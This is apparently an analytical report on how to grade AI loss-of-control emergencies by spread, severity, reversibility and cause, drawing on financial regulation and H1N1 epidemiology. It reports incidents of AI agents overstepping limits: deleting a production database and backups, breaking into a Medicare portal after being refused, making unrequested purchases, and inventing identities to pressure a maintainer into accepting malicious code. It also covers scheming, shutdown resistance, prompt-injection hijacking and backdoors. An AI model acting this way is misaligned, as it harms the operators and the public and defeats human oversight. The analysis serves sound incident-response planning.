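The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has published a scale for AI systems escaping human control, with levels that rise mainly with spread. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted the scale from a method intelligence agencies use, in which analysts list the signs of a coming threat in advance and then record the ones they see. Their list has seven warning behaviours: scheming, manipulating people, deceiving people, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing a goal the designers never intended, and drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

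| Level | Where and how often people see warning behaviours | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Nowhere | None |
| 1, low | Only in research or controlled evaluations | None |
| 2, medium | In isolated production incidents, or in several research findings that point to the same behaviour | None |
| 3, high | In multiple production incidents, with a consistent pattern across deployments or uses | Two or more behaviours occur together; behaviours that were sporadic become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
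| 4, severe | In widespread production incidents | Three or more behaviours occur in a single case; systems conceal what they are doing; measurable harm has occurred; systems can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Effects may cascade across connected systems or critical infrastructure | Controls are fundamentally compromised, corrections don't work, and people, the economy and national security suffer harm at scale |

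"Production" means real use outside a laboratory. Levels 0 to 3 depend mostly on where misbehaviour occurs, and then on how often. Harm becomes a condition only at level 4, where it is one of several. The steps are labelled "severity levels", but a model that misled customers in many ways could reach level 3 without injuring anyone or costing anyone money.

Reversibility also matters near the top of the scale, where the line between levels 3 and 4 marks the point above which nobody can restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from 3 to 4 depends on whether people can still, in theory, reverse the situation. This doesn't fully match the written conditions, because a widespread incident that operators could undo in an afternoon would meet one condition for level 4 but still fall below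 the line.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on severity and persistence instead. The lowest grade, deviation, covers events that do some harm but too little to meet US government thresholds for a national-level event. Bounded loss of control means great damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. A thousand harmless deceptions would get the lowest grade on this scale, if any, while Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors would treat them as a serious warning.

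There is good reason to consider spread, because their scale is meant to give notice before harm occurs, and a behaviour that has moved from the laboratory into ordinary products is presumably closer to causing harm. They warn that by level 4 the systems involved may already be widely used.

The scale's weakness is that it counts incidents without dividing by the number of sessions. If a company doubles its customers, the same fault will cause roughly twice as many incidents, and the level may rise even though no session has become riskier. Better monitoring has the same effect, so a developer that searches 141,006 runs and publishes what it finds will raise the level in a way that a developer that never looks will not.

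Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on the present situation in February 2026. On 6 August, after the disclosures about Hugging Face, Anthropic's evaluations and the UK tests, the Institute placed all three incidents at level 2. It reasoned that the agents had acted on real systems and that the incidents shared one warning behaviour, acquiring resources without permission.

The same facts could support other levels. All three incidents began in evaluations, and level 1 is for behaviours that appear only in research or evaluations. In the Hugging Face case, the Institute identified two warning behaviours, which is enough for level 3. It also noted that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle and given up, which looks like the growing sophistication mentioned in level 3. In the most serious UK case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and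 invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. The Institute for Security and Technology found three warning behaviours there, and three in a single case is one of the conditions for level 4. The level 4 definition separates its conditions with semicolons and doesn't specify whether one is enough.

Level 2 is reasonable if spread alone sets the level, because there were few incidents and all of them came from testing. It is harder to defend if the other conditions count too. For now the choice has limited consequences, since the scale does not yet attach response measures to each level and detailed advice on mitigation is left to later publications. A company that used the scale to decide when to switch off a model would first need to decide whether the other conditions count.

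### Thresholds for banks, and adding incidents together

European financial regulators have gone further and put numbers on spread. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law on the computer systems of banks, insurers and similar firms, which must report major incidents to their supervisors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" with a set of thresholds. Among them are:

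- more than 10% of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime for a service that supports critical functions
- an impact in at least two EU member states
- costs and losses that exceed €100,000, or are likely to

Further thresholds cover transactions, lost data and reputation. To count as major, an incident must affect a critical service and meet two of the thresholds. The exception is a malicious break-in that may lead to loss of data, which counts as major without meeting a second threshold if it affects a critical service.

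The Commission set two thresholds, 10% of clients and 100,000 clients, because financial firms vary so much in size. For a bank with 20,000 clients, 10% is 2,000 people, and the 100,000 threshold could never apply. For a bank with 30 million, 10% is three million, so an incident would reach the fixed number long before it reached the share. The two are equal at one million clients. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At that size the 10% share would hardly ever matter, and a fault that affected more than one user in 8,000 would exceed the fixed number. AI planners could sensibly borrow the two-part design, but they would need to choose new figures.

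The two-member-state test would be even less selective for a chatbot used worldwide, since one affected user in Lyon and another in Turin might satisfy it. The Commission included the test to capture cross-border effects and left the other thresholds to cover the size of an incident within one country. Counting countries helps decide which authorities need to know about an incident, but it is a poor measure of the incident's size.

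Firms that can't determine how many clients an incident affected must estimate the number from comparable periods. An AI developer would face the same difficulty and might estimate how common misbehaviour is from a sample of sessions. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 sessions, more than a third of samples of that size would contain no cases. Detecting rare faults therefore requires very large samples, or a search aimed at the sessions where trouble is most likely.

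The Commission also takes repeated small failures into account, because they can point to serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. Incidents that are too small to be major on their own count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. Firms have to check for this every month, though the smallest are exempt.

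Adding incidents together can change whether a bank must report them. Suppose a bank's AI agent overcharges two clients a day, one in France and one in Spain, and correcting the errors costs the bank €1,000 a day. Each day's incident meets only one threshold, because it affects clients in two member states. Over six months the cost reaches about €180,000, so the combined incident also meets the cost threshold. If the agent supports a critical service, the bank must then report the combined incident.

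Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that AI rules also need a provision for combining incidents. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining several. They included such a rule in their own scheme for international escalation, which they tested on ten incidents. Responders would group incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use.

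DORA's rule on recurring incidents could miss widespread AI faults if it were copied unchanged. Each financial firm adds up its own incidents, but a fault in a popular model may appear once in each of 600 companies, so none of them would have a recurring incident. Only the developer, or an authority that received all 600 reports, could combine them. The word "apparent" in the rule is worth keeping because it lets a firm combine incidents on a first impression of the cause. If responders had to wait for a full investigation, the total would often come too late to help.

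### Harm that never stops

Thresholds of this kind are based on the assumption that an incident begins and ends, but some harms from AI may do neither. Gomez and colleagues call them standing conditions, meaning continuous, low-level harms across a large population, with no clear start and no single event that responders could isolate. Their main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots.

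OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap somewhat. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first group at about 560,000 people and the other two at about 1.2 million each, based on 800 million weekly users. Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counts these separately.

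These figures count users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. As OpenAI points out, mental illness exists in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have some who are mentally ill even if it harmed nobody. The number of users harmed could be a small fraction of 560,000, or a large one if ChatGPT makes many people's symptoms worse without anyone noticing.

A tier that depended on spread would get stuck at one level when harm is continuous. A trigger of 100,000 affected users in two countries would fire in the first week and every week after. Responders would soon ignore it, or the developer would have to keep emergency measures in force permanently. If planners excluded continuous harms to avoid this, no amount of such harm could ever raise the tier.

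Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a somewhat easier case. Thousands of users, acting separately, used it to make sexualised images of real people who had not consented, including minors. Gomez and colleagues cite figures from the research group AI Forensics that put the peak at about 6,700 such images an hour. They suggest that one image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and the whole pattern across millions of images 4 or 5. Responders who assessed the images one at a time would never have escalated. Assessing them together solves much of this problem, because they had a common cause, which was that the model produced such images when asked. The rate also had a peak, so there was a change to detect.

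For harms without such a peak, Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, rather than on its presence. Banks already treat fraud this way. They expect some every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

The proposal would be introduced in three steps. First, developers and regulators would agree on categories of harm, because companies now measure different things. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis and mania, while Anthropic has looked for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that users surrender their own judgement to the model. Second, developers would measure continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, as they do now. The last step would be to set the triggers, such as a sudden spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a fixed period, or a rate above a set limit for one kind of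 harm. Anthropic's data show why a sustained rise should be a trigger. In 1.5 million conversations, the company found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

A rise above the baseline in misbehaving sessions is a better early signal than a rise in harmful ones, provided the developer can detect misbehaviour without waiting for a user to complain. Suppose the file-deleting agent has 100 misbehaving sessions a day, two of them harmful, and the fault becomes twice as common overnight. Misbehaving sessions rise to about 200, a jump that chance would practically never produce if sessions fail independently of one another. Harmful sessions rise to about four, but chance alone would give four or more on about one day in seven at the old rate.

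Detection is hard when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 are in distress, and a classifier finds all of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It flags about 17 users in 10,000. If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the figure falls to about 12, a drop of nearly 30%, even though the same number of users are in distress. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A developer would need to run the old and new classifiers side by side for a while to tell how much of a drop came from the change in software.

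Growth in the number of users causes a similar confusion. If ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users to a billion and 0.07% of them still showed signs of psychosis or mania, the number of people affected would rise from 560,000 to 700,000. That could set off a trigger based on the count but not one based on the rate. The rate is the better test of whether the model has become more dangerous, but the count determines how many crisis counsellors people will need.

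Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has enough data for reliable baselines yet. There are few recorded AI incidents, and private developers hold most of the data on everyday conversations. They expect developers will have to pool their data over a long period. Until there are common rules, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

A baseline also doesn't show whether the usual level is acceptable. If a chatbot had been making 50,000 people a week seriously worse since its release, that would look normal, and a trigger that responded only to change would never fire. Slow growth could also go undetected if the developer kept updating the baseline to match recent weeks. A limit on the absolute level of harm would cover both cases, but someone has to decide where to set it. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to state in advance the point at which disruption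 to an important service becomes intolerable.

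## Severity: measuring harm while an emergency is under way

A limit on harm is useful only if responders can tell during the emergency whether the harm has reached it. Epidemiologists have long experience of this problem, yet by early May 2009 the available figures for how deadly H1N1 was in Mexico differed by a factor of about 90, depending on which deaths and which cases one counted. Responders to an AI emergency will have to make similar choices about what to count, with much poorer records.

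### Why early fatality ratios mislead

The case-fatality ratio, the usual measure of a disease's severity, is the share of cases that end in death. During an outbreak, both the case count and the death count are too low. Doctors mostly see people ill enough to seek help, so the case count leaves out many mild cases, which makes the ratio too high. The death count is incomplete because some people already counted as cases will die later, and this makes the ratio too low.

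The missing cases can far outnumber the known ones. In the United States, laboratories had confirmed 43,677 cases of H1N1 by the end of July 2009. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* that the true number was between 1.8 million and 5.7 million, so laboratories had confirmed at most about one case in 40.

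A change in testing can also make a virus look as if it is getting worse when it isn't. Until 20 May 2009, about 3% of people with confirmed H1N1 infections in Milwaukee were in hospital, but the share then rose to between 6% and 8%. *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) attributes the rise to the city testing fewer people with mild symptoms.

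The delay before death matters most when an outbreak is growing fast. *Fatal cases associated with pandemic influenza A (H1N1) reported in Greece* found that patients died on average 16 days after their first symptoms. Suppose every death takes 16 days and cases double every six days, roughly the rate that epidemiologists estimated for Mexico in April. Today's deaths are then among people who fell ill when the epidemic was about a sixth of its present size, so the true fatality ratio is about six times the apparent one. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, devised a correction based on the time from first symptoms to death. It uses only confirmed cases, so it doesn't account for mild cases that were never confirmed.

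These two errors push the ratio in opposite directions, but they would cancel out only by luck. The table shows how much the ratio for H1N1 depended on what people counted.

| Place and period in 2009 | Deaths counted | Divided by | Fatality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, to 4 May | 29 confirmed | 822 confirmed cases | 3.5% |
| Mexico, to 30 April | 101 confirmed or suspected | About 23,000 estimated infections | 0.4% |
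| Mexico, to 30 April | 9 confirmed | About 23,000 estimated infections | 0.04% |
| New York and Milwaukee, April to July | Estimated from hospital and death records | Cases with symptoms, estimated from visits to doctors | 0.048% |
| New York, April to July | Confirmed, adjusted for missed deaths | Cases with symptoms, estimated from a telephone survey | 0.007% |

The epidemiologists estimated the 23,000 infections in Mexico from infections among visitors, rather than by counting cases in Mexico. Other countries were testing people who came back from Mexico with symptoms, and probably missed few infections among them. If visitors and residents were equally likely to catch the virus, the same share of each group would have been infected. Depending on the model and on how long visitors stayed, this method gave between 6,000 and 32,000 infections, and a fatality ratio between 0.3% and 1.8%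 if all the suspected deaths were due to H1N1. The central estimate was 0.4%, which suggested a pandemic less severe than that of 1918 and comparable to that of 1957. But 92 of the 101 deaths were only suspected, and without them the central estimate falls to 0.04%.

The later American estimate rested on better records. For their main estimate, Presanis and her co-authors calculated the risk of death in steps. About half the people with symptoms saw a doctor, 2.9% of those who did were admitted to hospital, and 2.7% of hospital patients died. Multiplying these figures gives a death rate of about 0.04% among people with symptoms, and deaths outside hospital add about 0.01%. The full calculation gave 0.048%, with a range of 0.026% to 0.096%.

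Presanis and colleagues also made a simpler estimate from a telephone survey in which about 12% of New Yorkers reported a flu-like illness. Dividing deaths by that many cases gave a ratio of only 0.007%. However, people tend to over-report such illnesses. In two surveys in 2003, when the city had no known influenza outbreak, around 20% of New Yorkers reported a flu-like illness in the previous month. The researchers therefore treated 0.007% as a lower bound. The estimates from their two methods differed by a factor of seven, even though two well-equipped health departments had collected the data. The paper came out in December 2009, long after governments had to decide whether to order vaccine.

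### Fatality ratios and total deaths

The early ratios were mostly too high, but the 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths were only a fraction of the true number. In *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic*, Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012) estimated that the virus caused 201,200 deaths from respiratory disease and 83,300 from cardiovascular disease, about 15 times the confirmed number. Even when doctors test a patient who dies, the virus may no longer be detectable, according to the US public health agency (CDC, 2012).

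The new total was uncertain. CIDRAP News' *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012) gives a range from 151,700 to 575,400. The researchers had fatality ratios from only five rich countries, which they had to adjust for the rest of the world, and they attributed just over half the deaths to Africa and Southeast Asia. But Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had given them some advice, said any reasonable estimate would be far above the confirmed count. When European parliamentarians accused the WHO in 2010 of exaggerating the pandemic, nobody had published a comparable global estimate.

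"Severity" can mean the harm in a typical case or the total harm, and the two measures can put the same emergency in different tiers. H1N1 was mild for nearly everyone who caught it but still killed a great many people, because so many caught it. The total also depends on whether one counts deaths or years of life lost. Seasonal influenza kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year by the WHO's estimate, so by deaths alone the 2009 pandemic looks ordinary, though the seasonal and pandemic estimates come from different methods. But seasonal influenza mostly kills the old, while 80% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65. Dawood's team estimated that the pandemic's victims lost 9.7 million years of life, 3.4 times as many as they would have lost if their ages had been typical of seasonal influenza deaths.

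The American Pandemic Severity Index of 2007 rated a pandemic solely by the share of patients who died, according to *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017). It assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill, or about 93 million people in a country of 309 million. Early reports of confirmed American cases suggested a fatality ratio of 0.3%, which would imply about 280,000 deaths. The later estimate of 0.048% would imply about 44,000. If an official had applied the index in May 2009, the rating would have depended as much on the testing policy as on how deadly the virus was.

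Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013), in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*, propose scoring how easily a virus spreads separately from how ill it makes people. Transmissibility is scored from 1 to 5, using measures such as the share of a patient's household who also fall ill. Clinical severity is scored from 1 to 7, using the fatality ratio, the share of patients who need a hospital, and deaths per hospital admission. Where several measures are available, the score is their median, which limits the effect of one that is badly wrong. The 2009 pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity, while the 1918 pandemic was near the top of both scales.

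Separate scores also help officials choose measures. If a virus spreads widely but causes mild illness, schools and employers need to prepare for absences. If it spreads no faster than seasonal influenza but makes people much sicker, early treatment matters more. The scores can also differ by age. In 2009, children and teenagers scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity, while people over 65 scored 2 and 4.

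Since early data are poor, the first assessment only places each quantity in the lower or upper half of its range. For this assessment, Reed and colleagues raised the dividing line for the fatality ratio to ten times its later value, because the early American ratio in 2009 had been about ten times too high. This is a sensible way to handle a known bias, but it would not have settled whether the 2009 ratio was high or low. The dividing line is 1%, and officials are supposed to compare it with the upper end of the estimated range. The upper end for Mexico was 1.8%, which counts as high, while the American reports of 0.3% would probably have counted as low.

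The WHO later adopted a similar framework, with separate indicators for transmissibility, seriousness of disease, and impact on health services. *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) describes how Singapore applied it to ordinary influenza. Officials collected figures every week from hospitals, clinics and a public laboratory. For transmissibility and seriousness, they set alert thresholds at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years' data. The WHO's review committee had recommended this kind of regular practice after H1N1, but AI developers do not yet have an equivalent.

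### Ten kinds of harm without a common unit

Counts of AI harm will have the same two biases. The invented agent wrongly deletes files in 100 sessions a day, and the deletions do real harm in two of them. If users report both harmful cases but only eight of the other 98, the company will think 20% of these faults are harmful, when the true figure is 2%. If the agent leaks passwords instead of deleting files, thieves may not use them for months, so the early estimate could be much too low.

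People responding to an AI emergency also have to compare different kinds of harm. Epidemiologists can at least agree on what counts as a death, but an AI system might injure someone, empty a bank account, or publish a patient's psychiatric notes, and no single ratio measures all three.

The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each incident separately in ten categories, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Four cover bodily injury and damage to infrastructure, other property and the environment. The rest cover financial loss, breaches of privacy, unequal treatment, violations of human or civil rights, toxic or malicious content, and harm to democratic norms. The scale adds measurable criteria to an older classification by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

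A language model assigns the scores in two steps (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It first reads the reports of an incident and lists the harms, then rates each harm without seeing the reports' commentary, because the commentary had led to mistakes. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents seemed to have a score one or two points away from the one a person would have given. These differences were more common in categories that depend on how a report is worded than in categories that use numbers. They may be tolerable for studying trends, but if a tier changes at a score of 4, a one-point error could shut down a harmless system or leave a dangerous one running. The tracker also depends on published reports, which may not exist on the first day of an emergency.

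A harder problem appeared when Gomez and colleagues tested their scheme for international escalation, which uses the MIT categories and treats a score of 4 as severe. They had judged the sexualised images made with Grok to be a 4 or 5 when taken together, but under the scale's written criteria the images scored no higher than 3 in any one category. Psychological harm from chatbots also scored no higher than 3. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, but the scheme had no way to combine those scores. Regulators had plainly treated the harm as severe. Part of the trouble is that distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't fit any of the scale's descriptions well.

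Adding up the scores would not solve this. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for financial loss, so the sum would have no clear meaning. It could also count the same harm several times. If an agent leaks the therapy notes of 5,000 people and some of them lose their jobs, the leak might score 3 in each of privacy, financial loss and civil rights, although all the losses come from one disclosure.

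Planners could instead adopt a rule that three scores of 3 count as a 4. Responders could apply it quickly, and it would catch cases like the Grok images if they scored 3 in enough categories. But the result would depend on how finely the designers had divided the categories. If they split financial loss into losses to individuals and losses to companies, more incidents would reach the higher tier without doing more harm. A category for psychological harm, with its own descriptions of a 4 and a 5, seems a better remedy for the chatbot case. Someone would have to decide how much distress, in how many people, is as serious as the other harms that score 4.

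### Legal thresholds in the EU and California

EU and Californian law both define serious AI harm. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53, California's law on advanced models, defines catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds. A single incident meets them if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property.

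These laws mainly govern what companies must plan for and report, but a company writing an emergency plan might well borrow their definitions. The European definition would often be hard to apply. A death is clear enough once someone has linked it to the system, but "serious harm to a person's health" is harder to identify because a developer sees conversations and logs rather than patients. Gomez and colleagues also point out that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious". The clause on fundamental rights would take still more work, because a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, determine what would breach each one, and find a sign of the breach in its own data.

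The Californian thresholds are much easier to apply, but they are so high that many grave incidents fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. If nobody dies or suffers an injury that counts as serious, and the property damage is under $1 billion, the breach meets neither threshold. The hospital's corrupted records would also meet neither if 40 patients died after receiving the wrong drugs. SB 53 has other clauses with lower thresholds for particular events, such as the theft of a model's weights, but most of them also require that someone has been harmed.

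A plan that took its lower tier from the EU and its top tier from California would put a system that caused one death in the same lower tier as one that caused 50. The plan would need at least one more tier between the two, perhaps starting at five deaths or serious injuries, or at $10 million in losses. Those figures are arbitrary, as California's are, but responders could use them.

A company with more users is also more likely to reach a fixed number of injuries, even if each user faces the same risk. The same is true of any count of affected users.

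### Whether the harm can be undone

None of these scales measures reversibility separately, and only the EU's clause on infrastructure mentions it. Yet responders have time to investigate if they can undo the damage, and otherwise may have to act before they understand what happened.

The *Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) has three grades, which are deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It separates severity from persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm requires both keeping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and stopping any harmful process it has already begun. If an AI system released a virus, switching the system off would prevent further actions but wouldn't stop the virus.

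At the hospital, staff can remove the agent's access within minutes, which stops it from changing more records. Stopping the harm already under way takes longer, because nurses on every ward are still reading the wrong allergy entries. Even when every nurse knows not to trust them, the correct entries for 300 patients are still missing. The missing entries would not count towards persistence, which Stix and colleagues compare to stopping a row of dominoes while they are falling, excluding the work of standing them up again.

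Gomez's team includes that work in its test of irreversibility, which has four parts: whether people can contain the event, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and restore the state of society. The hospital may pass the first two parts within an hour and fail the third for 300 patients. The fourth is harder to judge, but nobody can undo a death from a wrong dose. This seems to me the better account of reversibility for choosing a tier, because harm that has stopped but can't be repaired is still worse than harm that leaves no trace.

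To set their three grades, Stix and her co-authors read 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, and the costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. In a 2011 US government risk assessment, a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it cost more than $1 billion, and they adjusted that threshold for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the middle grade. The other four fell into the top grade, which is defined by human extinction.

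They used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, because few of the scenarios contained enough detail to estimate the two separately. They argue that harm which takes longer to stop usually costs more. That is often true of power cuts and recessions, but using one figure for both removes a distinction that responders need. A $2 billion outage that engineers can repair in an afternoon gets the same persistence score as a $2 billion fault that they can't repair at all. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and that severity and persistence are not always equivalent.

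The lowest grade is also very broad. It includes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The purchase was a nuisance, but the deletion could have ruined the company if the data had been unrecoverable. Stix and colleagues didn't need to separate the two because they wanted to keep the term "loss of control" for disasters on a national scale. An emergency plan does need to separate them, because almost every event responders have faced so far would be in its bottom tier.

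Under the earlier rule for weighing the two errors, reversibility can greatly change the decision. Suppose needlessly suspending the agent does the hospital one unit of harm. If clean backups exist and a missed emergency would do four units, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 5. If there are no backups and a miss would do 49 units, it is worthwhile above 1 in 50. The same number of records may have been altered in both cases. A plan could therefore have responders check whether a tested backup exists before anyone has counted the injured. Engineers can usually find that out sooner than how many patients are at risk.

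Some losses of control have no obvious moment at which to measure the harm. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because people may be unable to identify when they lost it, and the damage may come much later. A company that gives an agent slightly more access every month might find that it can no longer remove the agent without stopping its own business, even though a scale based on harm would never have risen.

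### Harm that has not happened yet

The main objection to basing a tier on severity is that, if responders count only realised harm, the tier rises after the harm has occurred, when its measures can at best prevent more. Most of the triggers in the European and Californian laws have this defect, though SB 53's trigger for models that deceive their developers is an exception. If deaths lag behind infections by two weeks, a tier that depends on deaths lags by at least as long, and delays in reporting add to the lag.

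Responders can instead score potential severity, meaning the harm that would follow if nobody intervened. Gomez and colleagues tested this on a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. The realised harm scored only 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited the weakness. The event triggered an alert under their scheme because it was a near miss that had revealed a wider risk. Under a scheme based only on realised harm, it would have counted as a minor lapse.

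Potential severity is a forecast, however, and forecasts of harm are often poor. Presanis and colleagues projected how many Americans would die for each 10% of the population who fell ill in the autumn of 2009. One of their methods gave 7,800 to 29,000 deaths and the other 1,500 to 2,700. They had months of data on the virus, and doctors had studied related viruses for decades. People who respond to an AI agent's first unauthorized action may have an hour of logs and no similar incident to compare it with.

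If responders score the worst conceivable outcome, nearly every event will be a 5 and the scale will be useless, because almost any capable agent could do something terrible with enough time and luck. An agent with access to a company's email, for example, could in principle send a message that starts a bank run. Responders could instead forecast only what the system could do in the next 24 hours with the access it has now. For the hospital agent, that might include corrupting every record it can write to, but not attacking the power grid. This limit leaves out slow harms. It also leaves out harm from any new access the agent gains, so responders would have to repeat the forecast whenever its access changed.

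Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The theft of a model's weights is a good example. But the second condition looks too strict to me. If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a 2% chance of an emergency is enough to justify acting, and 2% is far from highly probable. Requiring a high probability protects developers from needless shutdowns, but it would exclude unlikely disasters, where waiting does the most harm.

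The drawback of this approach is that people can disagree about the score in good faith, and those with an interest in a low score will find it easier to defend one. A developer can hardly deny that 51 people are dead, but it can easily argue that an agent that has just copied a set of passwords was unlikely to use them. Recording realised and potential severity as separate scores would at least show outsiders which is a count and which is a judgement, even if a plan later combines them in a matrix or some other way.

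A forecast also depends on what caused the event. If an employee at the hospital gave the agent a bad instruction, the damage will probably stop once someone corrects it, and the other 600 hospitals are in little danger. If the agent altered the records unprompted, the same could happen at any of the others at any time. Until responders know the cause, they can score the harm so far but can't predict much about what comes next.

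## Strength of evidence: whether an AI system, and not a person, caused the harm

In the hospital example, the harm has three separate possible causes: the agent, an employee and an intruder. Real cases are often harder to classify because an AI system and at least one person usually both contributed. Someone gave the agent its task and permissions, and someone else may have written the text it was reading when the trouble began.

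*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October, sorts incidents involving AI agents by whether anyone instructed the agent. A control incident is a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the operator's explicit or implicit limits. It counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The same event can also be a cybersecurity incident, because that term refers to the target (a computer system or its data), while "control incident" refers to the source (the AI system).

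### Four causes under one definition

Sometimes a person directs the agent to do harm. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored hacking group linked to China, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The hackers ran the agent inside their own coordinating software until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Under the US definition, this was not a control incident, however many steps the agent took by itself, because it was doing what the hackers wanted. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless escalate the case immediately in their international scheme, where the test is whether an AI system was a causal factor, regardless of anyone's intentions.

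The agencies also treat it as instruction when an attacker hijacks someone else's agent with planted text. They apply the same rule to a model with a deliberate backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone built in to control the model later.

The Mitiga co-founder criticises this rule in TechRadar because it excludes victims of hijacked agents from the guidance. Hijacking is an attack, and companies already have procedures for attacks, but it also depends on a weakness in the model. Suppose a drug supplier's bulletin contains a hidden command, and agents in 600 hospitals read it. All 600 may obey. The attacker wrote the command, but it worked only because the model failed to separate the bulletin's contents from its instructions. That weakness will remain after the police have arrested the attacker.

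The classification also depends on how far back investigators trace the command. Suppose a hospital's billing agent, without being told to, leaves an instruction in a shared folder, and the hospital's records agent follows it and deletes files. An investigator who looks only at the deletion would probably call this a hijacking, while one who also traces where the instruction came from would find a control incident.

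People's mistakes can also enable an agent to cause harm. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the company's entire production database and the backups. The chief executive said that the agent could get past the guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. The database would have survived if the company had withheld that permission or if the agent had stopped and reported the problem, so the loss required both the human error and the agent's action.

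The agencies' definition of a control incident includes such cases. One of their examples is exploiting a weakness "introduced by human error", and they advise companies to expect agents to often find and use such weaknesses. The definition would also cover Anthropic's test incidents, in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner led to the unintended internet access.

But the action must also breach a limit to count. Few companies write down that an agent must not delete the production database, so whether a case like PocketOS's counts may depend largely on the word "implicit" in the definition. Including implicit limits makes the definition usable, but it also lets an operator describe almost any unwelcome result as a breach of a rule it never stated.

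In other cases, an agent does something nobody instructed it to do. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia when a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer, refused it some information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

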